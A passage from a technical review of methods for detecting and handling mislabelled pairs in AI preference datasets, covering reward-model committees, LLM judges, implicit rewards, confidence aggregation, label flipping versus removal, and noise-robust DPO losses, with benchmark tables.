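Public reward models avoid the memorisation problem if they were trained on different data, but when they fail, it is usually on unfamiliar kinds of text. Deng and colleagues used a Skywork reward model that ranked first for its size on RewardBench, yet on Anthropic-HH, selecting pairs by its margins worked slightly worse than selecting them at random. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows a pair in which the rejected answer is correct, but ArmoRM scores the wrong answer 6.2 points higher.

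Yeh and Li used a committee of six public reward models to reduce the dependence on any single model. A member votes against a label if it scores the rejected output higher. One version of the method acts on a pair when a majority (at least four members) vote against its label, and a stricter version requires all six. The size of the margins doesn't affect the votes, so the members can score on different scales. The method also doesn't require choosing what share of the data to remove.

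Voting works best when the members make different mistakes. If each of six members were wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the others, four or more would be wrong on the same pair only 1.7% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the committee would be wrong on 20% of pairs, just like a single member.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how similar reward models are. They pre-trained five language models that differed only in their random seed and turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, but when two with different pre-training had to pick the best of 16 new answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Models with the same pre-training tended to overrate each other's picks, so their errors overlapped more. Judging by the models' names, three of the six members of Yeh and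 Li's committee use the same pre-trained model, Gemma-2-27B. Those three need only one more vote for a majority.

*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) covers ensembles of reward models that share one large network and differ only in a small added part. Sharing the network saves memory and training time, but presumably also makes the models' errors more similar.

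### Prompted language models

A general language model can also score answers if prompted to. Yeh and Li had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade both outputs in each pair from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, harmlessness, detail and similar qualities. They treated a label as wrong if the rejected output got the higher grade. This method needs no training, and a researcher can change the criteria by rewriting the prompt.

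*Atla Selene Mini* notes that LLM judges are known to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own answers. When cleaning the data, Yeh and Li showed the judge the two outputs in random order. This stops position bias from favouring chosen or rejected outputs overall, but the bias can still decide the result for an individual pair. When they later used GPT-4o to compare finished models, they ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the grades, which doubles the cost.

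A prompted judge also struggles when both outputs are bad. Yeh and Li examined 50 pairs from Anthropic-HH that only GPT-4o had marked as unreliable and 50 that only the committee had. Most of these pairs had outputs of similar quality. When both outputs suggested something harmful, GPT-4o chose between them almost at random, so about half of these pairs stayed in the dataset. The committee's votes on them were more often split, so it was more likely to remove them.

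### The implicit reward of a small model

Deng and colleagues trained a copy of a three-billion-parameter language model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, then used the copy's implicit reward to score the full dataset. The scorer thus learns the dataset's standards from a small sample, and most of the labels it checks were not in its training data.

A model doesn't need to be good at writing answers to rank them. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Its implicit reward scored the valid route higher in 99.3% of new test pairs, although the model could not produce any valid routes itself.

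Implicit rewards are less reliable when the wording changes. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit rewards fit the training data about as well as an ordinary reward model. But on five kinds of unfamiliar data, implicit rewards were 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst.

Razin and colleagues traced the weakness to how implicit rewards are computed. An ordinary reward model computes its score from an internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for two answers that mean the same thing. An implicit reward adds up log-ratios for the specific tokens in the answer. Training an implicit reward can therefore raise the score of "rinse it with cold water" without raising the score of "run it under the cold tap", and may even lower it. In tests with six language models trained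 on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards generally did worse than ordinary reward models on paraphrased and translated answers. They did about as well or better on mathematics and code, so unfamiliar wording was a bigger problem for them than an unfamiliar subject.

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so long answers can also get extreme scores just because they are long. Dividing by the number of tokens corrects for this. Qi and colleagues report that their selection method also works without the correction.

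A scorer can also rank samples without judging their quality. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) weights each token by the difference between its frequency in all the chosen outputs and its frequency in all the rejected ones. It multiplies these weights by the log-probabilities that the language model gives the tokens, adds up the results for each sample, and keeps the 5% of samples with the lowest totals. The idea is that a model that hasn't yet learned the preferences gives low totals to samples that contain a lot of preference information. The weights ignore word order, so the words in "safe, not dangerous" and "dangerous, not safe" get the same weights.

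### How far the scorers agree

Deng and colleagues plotted the Skywork reward model's margins, which they call external margins, against the implicit margins from their small model. The correlation in these scatter plots was very weak on all four datasets they examined, though they give no coefficient. Pairs with high implicit margins had external margins ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. By contrast, implicit margins from models with one billion and three billion parameters were strongly correlated with each other, so the smaller model could replace the larger one for computing them.

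Both scorers can be useful even if their verdicts correlate weakly. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong and two scorers each judge 80% of the labels correctly, with independent errors. They would contradict each other on 32% of the pairs, and the correlation between their verdicts would be only about 0.3. But when the correlation is weak, the choice of scorer largely determines which pairs survive. This is also true of two ordinary reward models. Deng and colleagues built pairs with the largest possible margin under one reward model and found that many were near-ties under another, although the two models had similar results on RewardBench.

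### Why scores need a common scale

Combining two scorers makes sense if they capture different things, but adding up their scores doesn't work because each reward model can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this also makes the median or minimum of several models' raw scores meaningless, so they added a small penalty during training that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

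Margins avoid this problem but still differ in their units. Yeh and Li graded the answers of the same two language models with three reward models. The second language model's average was higher by 0.05 points with one reward model, 0.31 with another and 1.29 with the third. If the margins were simply added, those from the third reward model would dominate the total. With implicit rewards, the unit also depends on the factor $\beta$. Huang and colleagues combine an external and an implicit margin by subtraction, and point out that the ranking follows the external margin alone when $\beta$ is very small and the implicit margin alone when it is very large.

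Deng and colleagues solve this by converting every margin $m$ into a confidence between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{\text{clip}(m, L, U) - L}{U - L}$$

Clipping replaces any margin below $L$ with $L$ and any margin above $U$ with $U$, so a few extreme values can't stretch the scale. The researchers set $L$ to −2 for both scorers. They choose $U$ separately for each scorer, using a rule that places it near the top of the scorer's range and leaves very few margins above it.

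Suppose $U$ is 8 for the reward model and 18 for the implicit reward. An external margin of 6 then becomes (6 + 2) / 10 = 0.8, and an implicit margin of 10 becomes (10 + 2) / 20 = 0.6. These confidences are not real probabilities, because a margin of zero becomes 0.2 for the reward model and 0.1 for the implicit reward, while under the Bradley-Terry model it means a probability of 50%. By design, the conversion pushes near-ties towards the bottom of the ranking.

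### Combining the confidences

For $K$ scorers with confidences $p_1, \dots, p_K$, Deng and colleagues calculate the combined confidence that the label is right as

$$P = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i}{\prod_{i=1}^{K} p_i + \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - p_i)}$$

They call the method Bayesian aggregation. With confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.6}{0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.48}{0.56} \approx 0.86$$

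and with 0.9 and 0.2 it is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

The formula is easier to follow in odds. A confidence of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and 0.6 means 1.5 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1, or a confidence of 0.86, which is higher than either original confidence because both scorers support the label. In the second case, odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4 multiply to 2.25 to 1, so the low confidence pulls the high one down.

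Deng and colleagues call the method strict because a low margin from any scorer lowers a pair's rank, but a high margin from another scorer can make up for it. Confidences of 0.99 and 0.2 combine to 0.96, which ranks above the pair with 0.8 and 0.6. Only a confidence of exactly 0, from a margin of −2 or below, cannot be offset this way. If the other scorer's confidence is exactly 1 in that case, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and the program needs a special rule.

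The formula also assumes that right and wrong labels are equally common. If most labels are right, the combined figures are inaccurate, but the order of the pairs doesn't change, because the correction divides all the odds by the same number.

A more serious assumption is that the scorers are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know whether a label is right, one scorer's margin gives no further information about the other's. This fails when scorers share a source of error, such as the same pre-trained model, the same training labels or the same bias towards long answers. In the extreme case, entering the same scorer twice raises a confidence of 0.8 to 0.94 without any new evidence. The weak correlation between external and implicit margins makes the assumption more plausible for that combination, though it doesn't prove it. The two implicit scorers are strongly correlated, so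 using them together would come close to counting one scorer twice.

### Six pairs under two scorers

The six pairs below are invented. The confidences use the same limits as before, with $L$ at −2 for both scorers and $U$ at 8 for the reward model and 18 for the implicit reward.

| Pair | Content | External margin | Implicit margin | Confidences | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | chosen output answers the question, rejected one doesn't | 6 | 10 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.86 |
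| B | chosen output is long and polished but says little | 7 | 2 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.69 |
| C | two almost identical greetings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25, 0.10 | 0.04 |
| D | the labeller clicked the wrong output | −8 | −17 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| E | chosen output is somewhat clearer | 3 | 14 | 0.50, 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F | chosen output has familiar phrasing but a wrong fact | −1 | 16 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.50 |

If the budget allows only two pairs, the choice depends on both the scorer and the rule.

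| Rule | Kept by external margin | Kept by implicit margin |
|---|---|---|
| Largest signed margin | A, B | E, F |
| Largest absolute margin | B, D | D, F |
| Smallest signed margin | D, F | C, D |
| Smallest absolute margin | C, F | B, C |

Ranking by the largest combined confidence keeps A and E, the two pairs that neither scorer rates poorly. The two scorers alone would have kept entirely different pairs under the first rule. If we added a second implicit scorer with the same margins, F's combined confidence would rise from 0.50 to 0.90, level with A, and B's would fall from 0.69 to 0.36. F, the pair with the wrong fact, would overtake B only because we counted one scorer twice.

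### Signed and absolute margins

The sign of the *signed* margin shows whether the scorer supports the label, while the *absolute* margin shows only how far apart the two scores are. In the invented set, pair D is the one plain labelling mistake, and both scorers give it a negative margin that is further from zero than any other. A rule that keeps the largest absolute margins therefore ranks pair D first. A rule that keeps the smallest margins ranks pair D first by signed value and last by absolute value.

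Papers on reward margins or gaps don't always define them the same way. Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the smallest margins and state in a footnote that they rank by signed value. Their mathematical argument for small margins assumes that the data contains no negative ones, yet their ranking puts the most negative margins first. On a dataset with many wrong labels, the rule could therefore select many mislabeled pairs.

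Huang and colleagues define both external and implicit margins as absolute values. This matters a lot for the implicit margins, but it makes no difference to the external margins in their experiments, which were already positive because ArmoRM had also labelled the data. They score each pair by subtracting the implicit margin from the external one, so a pair ranks high when the reward model scores its two responses very differently but the language model has not yet learned the difference.

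In the example with the incorrect answer, the external margin is 6.2 and the implicit margin is −5.5. With signed values, the score would be 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7, nearly seven times the average, and the faulty pair would rank very high. With absolute values, the score is 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which is below average. Because the rule subtracts the absolute value, a strongly negative implicit margin lowers the pair's rank instead of raising it. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels more often on the top 10% of pairs chosen with absolute values than on the top 10% chosen with signed values.

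Developers can't use the training loss to detect that they have selected contradicted pairs. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell quickly both on the pairs with the most negative margins and on those with the most positive margins, although the two sets had opposite effects on the finished model. The loss stayed high on pairs with margins near zero.

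## Should a suspect pair be removed, relabelled or kept with less weight?

After a scorer flags a pair as suspect, the researcher can remove it, flip it (swap the chosen and rejected outputs) or give it less weight in training. If the original label was right, removing the pair wastes it, but flipping is riskier because it makes the label wrong.

How well flipping works depends on how often the flags are correct. If a share $q$ of the flagged pairs have the wrong label, flipping every flagged pair leaves an error rate of $1-q$ among them. The useful signal then shrinks by a factor of $2q-1$, just as it does with accidental errors. If 60% of the flags are correct, 25 flipped pairs provide as much information as one correctly labelled pair. If 90% are correct, about 1.6 flipped pairs do. If fewer than 50% are correct, flipping adds more errors than it fixes.

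### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

In their benchmark, PrefCleanBench, Yeh and Li compared removing suspect pairs with flipping their labels. They applied thirteen cleaning methods to each of four datasets and used DPO to fine-tune Llama3-8B on every cleaned version.

Ten of the methods come from five ways of flagging pairs, each with one version that removes the flagged pairs and another that flips their labels. Four of the five use scorers described earlier: a majority vote of six public reward models, a unanimous vote of the same six, the smallest average margins from eight reward models, and GPT-4o's grades. The fifth uses a difficulty score, which measures how much the prompt helps a language model to predict an output, and flags the pairs whose two outputs have the closest scores. The other three methods only remove data. One filters by the difficulty score of the chosen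 output. The last two use only the prompts, which they tag by topic, and keep the 6,000 with the most tags or the most varied tags.

A held-out reward model then scored the answers of every fine-tuned model. The table below shows the average scores, with removal first and flipping second in each cell.

| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
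| Majority vote | **7.287** / 7.010 | **4.253** / 4.028 | **8.478** / 3.179 | **6.834** / 5.458 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.278 / 6.842 | 4.050 / 4.020 | 3.273 / 3.201 | 5.211 / 5.371 |
| Smallest reward margins | 6.333 / 5.248 | 3.889 / 4.114 | 6.482 / 6.125 | 6.534 / 5.207 |
| GPT-4o's grades | 6.113 / 5.766 | 4.189 / 3.991 | 6.928 / 5.745 | 5.657 / 5.300 |
| Smallest difficulty gaps | 5.817 / 5.327 | 3.992 / 4.065 | 7.105 / 5.228 | 6.750 / 5.496 |
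| Difficulty of chosen output | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Most prompt tags | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Most varied prompt tags | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |

Removal by majority vote came first on all four datasets. Removing suspect pairs beat flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. Removal also beat the uncleaned data in 13 of 20 cases, while flipping did so in three.

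Yeh and Li's explanation is that flipping repairs only pairs in which the labeller picked the wrong output. They read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs mostly had clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged ones had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product data. Models tend to answer these with generic or invented text, and swapping which answer is preferred does not help. Some flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

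### How far to trust the benchmark

The average scores are stronger evidence than the GPT-4o comparisons. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, using 200 test prompts per dataset. Removal by majority vote scored between 65% and 77% but came first only on HelpSteer2. With 200 prompts, sampling error alone is six or seven percentage points in either direction.

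Counting ties as wins is a bigger problem. If a third of the comparisons were ties and the rest split evenly, a cleaning method with no effect would score 67%. Removing the pairs with the smallest reward margins from UltraFeedback scored 68.0%, although the average reward fell from 4.109 to 3.889. Flipping labels by unanimous vote on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 55.5%, although the average reward halved. A score below 50% is easier to interpret because it means the new model lost more than half of the comparisons. Removing pairs by GPT-4o's grades scored 49.0% on Anthropic-HH and 47.0% on HelpSteer2, even though GPT-4o was also the judge and used the same grading prompt.

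For the methods that need a removal rate, the figures above come from the best of the four rates that Yeh and Li tried. They conclude that the best rate lies between 20% and 30%. The scores for removal by reward margin don't show this clearly:

| Pairs removed | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| 10% | 6.143 | 3.992 | 5.998 | 5.657 |
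| 20% | 5.931 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
| 30% | 6.333 | 3.842 | 5.884 | 6.401 |
| 40% | 6.057 | 3.731 | 5.870 | 6.544 |

Only six of the 16 cleaned datasets beat the uncleaned version. On UltraFeedback, the score fell further with every increase in the removal rate, perhaps because GPT-4 had labelled the dataset consistently and left few mistakes to remove. On Anthropic-HH, the score went up, down, up and down again, which looks more like chance than an effect of the rate. Picking the best of four results that differ only by chance raises the reported figure by about one standard deviation on average. Yeh and Li also didn't choose the rate by a single measure. They reported the one with the highest win-tie rate for UltraFeedback and the one with the highest average reward for PKU-SafeRLHF. This selection problem doesn't affect the majority vote, which needs no removal rate.

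The PKU-SafeRLHF results for the two votes are hard to explain. Removing the pairs that all six reward models oppose halved the score, yet removing the pairs that at least four oppose, which include all of the first set, raised the score by a third. Yeh and Li don't discuss this, and they give one figure per method with no spread over repeated runs.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from removing wrong labels. The two methods that select data using only the prompts, without checking labels, raised the Anthropic-HH score to about 6.7 while keeping a small fraction of the data. A random subset of the same size would show whether the choice of prompts mattered, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

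The majority vote was more reliable when Yeh and Li changed other parts of the set-up. Across eight training algorithms and four datasets, removing suspect pairs raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. The largest exception was CPO, a method related to DPO, whose score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.920 to 4.305. Across five base models, removal always helped on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but it helped in only five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The first two datasets contain many harmful requests, so part of the benefit may come from discarding pairs with two harmful answers. When a different reward model scored the results, no cleaning method beat training on the uncleaned UltraFeedback data.

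### Flipping labels by the million

*Skywork-Reward-V2* seems to contradict PrefCleanBench. Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs, kept 26 million and discarded the rest. It trained one reward model on the kept pairs and another on the kept pairs plus discarded pairs with their labels flipped. The second model averaged 88.6 on seven public tests of reward models, compared with 85.8 for the first.

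The filter behind these flips took a lot of human work. Over eight rounds, annotators verified fewer than 500,000 pairs. They had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run before judging it. Language models labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified examples in the prompt. The developers trained a "gold" reward model only on the human-verified pairs. They trained a second reward model on the language models' labels and selected the version that was most accurate on the human-verified pairs. The large-scale filter then kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the second reward model or the language models.

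The developers tested the filter by sampling pairs it had kept and pairs it had flipped, and asking people whether they agreed with each decision. They repeated the test with older public reward models.

| Filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older Skywork model, 8 billion parameters | 69% | 57% |
| Older Skywork model, 27 billion parameters | 72% | 61% |
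| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| Second reward model alone | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model alone | 84% | 88% |
| Gold model and second model | 86% | 92% |

If we treat human agreement as correctness, the value of flipping differs greatly between these filters. At 57% agreement, about 50 flipped pairs carry as much information as one correctly labelled pair, while at 92% it takes only 1.4. The older 27-billion-parameter model belongs to the same series as one member of Yeh and Li's committee. If the committee's flags were about as accurate on their data as that model's, flipping would have added little information and many errors, so the two studies may not disagree.

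Combining the two older models didn't improve on the larger one alone. This may be because the models are similar. Yeh and Li chose their committee from the RewardBench leaderboard, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 16 of the leaderboard's top 20 models share a base model or have very similar training data.

The developers also ran the first eight rounds without human guidance, using only a reward model and language models. Flipping then lowered the benchmark score in seven of nine measurements, but the final score was slightly higher with flipped pairs (74.5) than without them (74.2). With human guidance, flipping raised the final score from 79.0 to 83.0. The human review needs to be thorough, however. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two outputs improved a reward model by 0.4 points, while those who followed the full procedure improved it by 3.2.

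These results are for reward models, whereas Yeh and Li measured the language models trained on the cleaned pairs. The large-scale stage also excluded pairs with original human labels, because the developers had used them all in the first stage. Most of the flips therefore corrected AI-generated labels, whose errors may be more consistent and easier to reverse than those in human labels.

### Deleting and repairing in Anthropic-HH

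*First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) compares deletion with repair on the human labels of Anthropic-HH. Its method for finding suspect pairs is based on the Shapley value, which in game theory measures a player's contribution by averaging what the player adds to every possible group of the others. Here the players are pairs with similar prompts, which a language model is given as worked examples before it predicts which output the labeller chose.

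Each pair has 15 such neighbours, which can form 32,768 groups. To avoid testing every group, the researchers gave the model one neighbour at a time and measured how much each one changed the log-probability of the recorded label. A label is suspect if it becomes much less likely once the model is given people's labels for similar pairs. It is also suspect if its probability was very low to begin with, in which case the neighbours tend to raise it sharply.

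The method flagged 8,500 of 160,800 pairs. The researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, compare each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. Gemini found fault with 32.4% of the flagged pairs, compared with 14.9% of randomly chosen ones. A similar audit of the test set found a clear error in a pair where a user who has had a few drinks asks about driving home. The chosen output suggests trying to drive as a test, and the rejected one suggests a bus or an Uber.

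Only 32.4% of the flagged pairs were mislabelled, so flipping all of them would have created more errors than it fixed. The repaired dataset flips only the 2,890 pairs that Gemini judged to be the wrong way round and drops 974 in which both outputs were faulty. Song and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version of the data, then measured how often its implicit reward was higher for the chosen output.

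| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy, original test labels | Accuracy, repaired test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 160,490 | 68.45% | 69.18% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 156,660 | 68.76% | 69.57% |
| Confirmed errors repaired | 159,516 | 68.96% | 69.77% |
| Flagged pairs deleted without Gemini | 152,146 | 68.79% | 69.71% |

Repair gained about half a percentage point, or 44 of 8,535 test pairs, which is too little to rank the treatments. A second repair run, with a different random seed and an earlier version of the training program, reached only 68.55% on the original labels. The deletion run reached 68.76% with that same earlier version, so deletion was slightly ahead in the fairest comparison available.

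Song and colleagues also took a checkpoint from four fifths of the way through training and continued from it with five seeds on the repaired dataset and five on the uncleaned one. The average difference on the repaired test set was 0.15 points. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, every run on repaired data beat every run on uncleaned data, by 3.6 points on average. The model had learned Gemini's corrections, but this doesn't show that the corrections were right, because Gemini had determined both the training repairs and the test labels. When Gemini and two other language models checked the flagged test pairs, all three agreed on only 48% of them.

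The gain may be small because the audit left most of the errors in place. Confirmed errors made up 2.4% of the training data, while Gemini's verdicts on random pairs suggest that it would fault about 15%. The model also didn't learn many of the wrong labels when trained with DPO on the uncleaned data. Near the end of training, its implicit reward agreed with only 41% of the confirmed wrong labels, compared with 71% of the labels in a clean sample.

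### Losses that expect wrong labels

A trainer can also keep every pair and change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as having a fixed chance of being wrong and trains towards a mixture of the two possible labels. If that chance is set to 20%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39 and rises beyond it, which prevents extreme confidence.

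Conservative DPO doesn't undo the effect of noise, though. In the earlier example with a 90% preference and 20% noise, the correct margin was 2.2 and ordinary training gave 1.05. Conservative DPO with the right error rate would give 0.59, which is even further from the correct margin.

*Robust DPO*, which Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects the margin instead. It subtracts a share of the loss for the opposite label and divides the result by one minus twice the error rate, so that the effects of wrong labels cancel out on average. In the example, this restores the margin of 2.2. At a 40% error rate, the division multiplies everything by five, including chance variation, and at 50% the divisor is zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends assuming an error rate between 5% and 20%, a range lower than most published estimates for preference data.

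Wang, Liu and colleagues developed a loss that makes the same correction without the subtraction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Delta) = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the margin and $\eta$ is the assumed share of labels flipped by accident. Apart from a constant, the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded label given that flip rate. When $\eta$ is zero, it becomes the ordinary loss.

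With $\eta$ at 20%, $a$ is 0.25 and the loss for a single pair cannot exceed 1.39. At a margin of −5, its slope has size 0.02, compared with 0.99 for the ordinary loss, so a pair whose label strongly conflicts with the model's scores has almost no influence. The slope is steepest at a margin of about −0.7, among pairs whose two responses the model scores similarly. This resembles removal, except that a pair can regain influence if the model changes. The ordinary loss gives a large influence both to wrong labels and to correct ones that the model has not yet learned, while this loss gives little to either.

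In the label-flipping tests described earlier, the new loss did much better than DPO. The table gives the win rates of the three-billion-parameter Llama model against its starting point.

| Loss | Anthropic-HH, no labels flipped | Anthropic-HH, 40% flipped | TL;DR, no labels flipped | TL;DR, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
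| Robust DPO | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| Unbiased DPO (the new loss) | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |

Correcting for label noise may not explain all of the new loss's improvement over DPO. Across all the Llama tests on these two datasets, DPO averaged 71.4%, IPO 81.8% and the new loss 85.9%. IPO is a DPO variant that aims for a fixed margin and doesn't model wrong labels, so limiting overconfidence in another way can achieve most of the improvement.

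### What these losses assume about noise

All three corrections assume that labelling errors are random and occur at a single rate below 50%. Robust DPO also needs a good estimate of that rate. Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that their loss still finds the right solution if the trainer sets $\eta$ too high, so an overestimate should be safe. However, the proof assumes that every pair has a definite right answer, and near-ties don't have one.

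Overestimating label noise makes the model exaggerate preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer one output and accidental errors flip 10% of the labels, so that it wins 66% of the recorded comparisons. If the trainer assumes 20% noise, the model learns to predict a preference of 77%. At an assumed 30%, the prediction rises to 90%. At 40%, the loss pushes the margin up without limit, so the prediction approaches 100%.

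Noise also varies from prompt to prompt. Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest setting $\eta$ at least as high as the noise on the worst pair. If labellers are close to guessing on some pairs, $\eta$ would have to approach 50%, where the loss becomes flat and the model learns nothing. No setting below 50% is high enough when a systematic error makes most labellers choose the worse output.

SelectiveRM, a method from Pan and colleagues, does not assume a single noise rate. It trains a reward model on individually rated answers and compares each rating with the model's scores for answers of similar meaning. A match is poor if the meanings differ or the rating and score disagree. At every step, the method uses only the best matches, up to a fixed share of the data, and ignores the rest. The best share is roughly one minus the overall noise rate, so the trainer still has to estimate how much noise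 there is, but not where it is.

Researchers tested SelectiveRM by flipping some labels in HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. The method reduced the mean squared error on unaltered test labels from 0.083 to 0.063. When its reward model guided the fine-tuning of a language model, the score on HarmBench, a safety test, rose only from 0.727 to 0.745. SelectiveRM relies on wrong labels being inconsistent with their neighbours, so it can't catch systematic errors.

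Two other methods from 2026 estimate during DPO training how suspicious each pair is. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats a pair as possibly clean, flipped or tied, and shifts weight towards the reversed label as a flip becomes more likely. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gave the flipped pairs an average flip probability of 0.47 and the others 0.20. A randomly chosen flipped pair had a higher flip probability than a randomly chosen unflipped pair about 73% of the time. These estimates depend on a model that is still learning, so early corrections are risky. Lengthening the initial phase from 7% to 30% of training raised the average score on three benchmarks from 71.0 to 73.6.

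*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which leaves most pairs at full weight and gives suspect ones less weight without reversing them. In its language-model experiments, it flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the untouched ones. With 20% of labels flipped, that means about 60 correct flags and 100 false ones in every 1,000 pairs. Even in the best case, only half of the flags were correct, and at that rate reversing the flagged pairs brings no benefit. A judge still preferred the resulting model to one trained with ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The ordinary DPO model had the better labels, so part of the advantage must come from something other than correcting flips.

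Removing suspect pairs can still help when training uses a noise-robust loss. Robust DPO was one of eight training algorithms Yeh and Li tested, and removal by majority vote raised its average reward on all four datasets, for example from 4.240 to 5.390 on Anthropic-HH. On uncleaned data, robust DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO on all four, the opposite of what Wang, Liu and colleagues found. The studies used different models and graders, and Wang, Liu and colleagues searched for the best settings for every loss they compared. Robust DPO may need that search because its result depends on an error rate that nobody knows for a real dataset.

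## Is it better to keep pairs with large score gaps or small ones?

Removing or reweighting suspect pairs addresses labels that may be wrong, but developers who want a much smaller dataset also have to choose among pairs whose labels look fine. Researchers disagree about which of these to keep. Some favour pairs with large reward margins, which they call easy because one output is clearly better. Others favour pairs with small margins, which they call hard, because a model gains little from comparisons it already gets right. Both groups report that their selections outperform random subsets of the same size, and sometimes the full dataset.

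### How much one pair moves the model

The gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the current implicit margin of the model being trained for that pair.

| Size of the margin | Weight if the model agrees with the label | Weight if the model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

Suppose the model already favours the salt answer to the wine stain question by a margin of 5. Another training step on that pair would barely change the model. A pair with a margin of 0 has about 75 times the weight, so the model learns far more from it if the label is right, but moves just as far in the wrong direction if the label is wrong.

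In a rough calculation that assumes the pushes simply add up, 100 near-ties with 10% mislabelled give a net push of 0.5 × (90 − 10) = 40. The same number of pairs with margins of size 2, of which 2% are mislabelled, give 0.12 × 98 − 0.88 × 2, or about 10. The net push from near-ties falls to 10 when about 40% of their labels are wrong, so they are the better choice until then. Near-ties in Anthropic-HH may be past that point. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues checked pairs with margins near zero, GPT-4 disagreed with about 46% of the labels.

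### The case for small margins

Qi and colleagues base their selection method on this weight. If no margin is negative, the weight is highest at zero and shrinks as the margin grows, so the model should learn the most per step from the pairs with the smallest margins. They also argue from information theory that a label carries the most information when the model gives each output a 50% chance of being preferred, because the entropy, or uncertainty, of its prediction is then highest.

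To test this, they computed implicit margins with a public Llama 3 model already trained with DPO, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins. They used these subsets to train two-billion-parameter reward models and to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter language model with DPO. One of the four datasets, SHP, contains human preferences, and the other three have mostly automatic labels.

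| Dataset | Reward model accuracy: smallest margins | Random 10% | Full dataset | DPO win rate: smallest margins | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

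The accuracies are from RewardBench, and the win rates are length-controlled and from AlpacaEval. The best evidence for keeping pairs with small margins is that they beat the random subset in all eight comparisons. They also beat it for a reward model trained on Anthropic-HH, by 70.5% to 68.0%.

The comparison with the full dataset is less clear. For reward models, the full dataset did better on three of the four datasets in the table and on Anthropic-HH. Qi and colleagues write that their subsets beat it in over 67.5% of cases, but in their table of reward model results the subsets won 11 of 20 comparisons, counting every category and the totals. For DPO, the small-margin subsets clearly beat the full dataset on Skywork and RLHFlow and roughly tied with it on the other two. On Skywork even the random subset beat the full dataset, so selection doesn't explain all of that gain.

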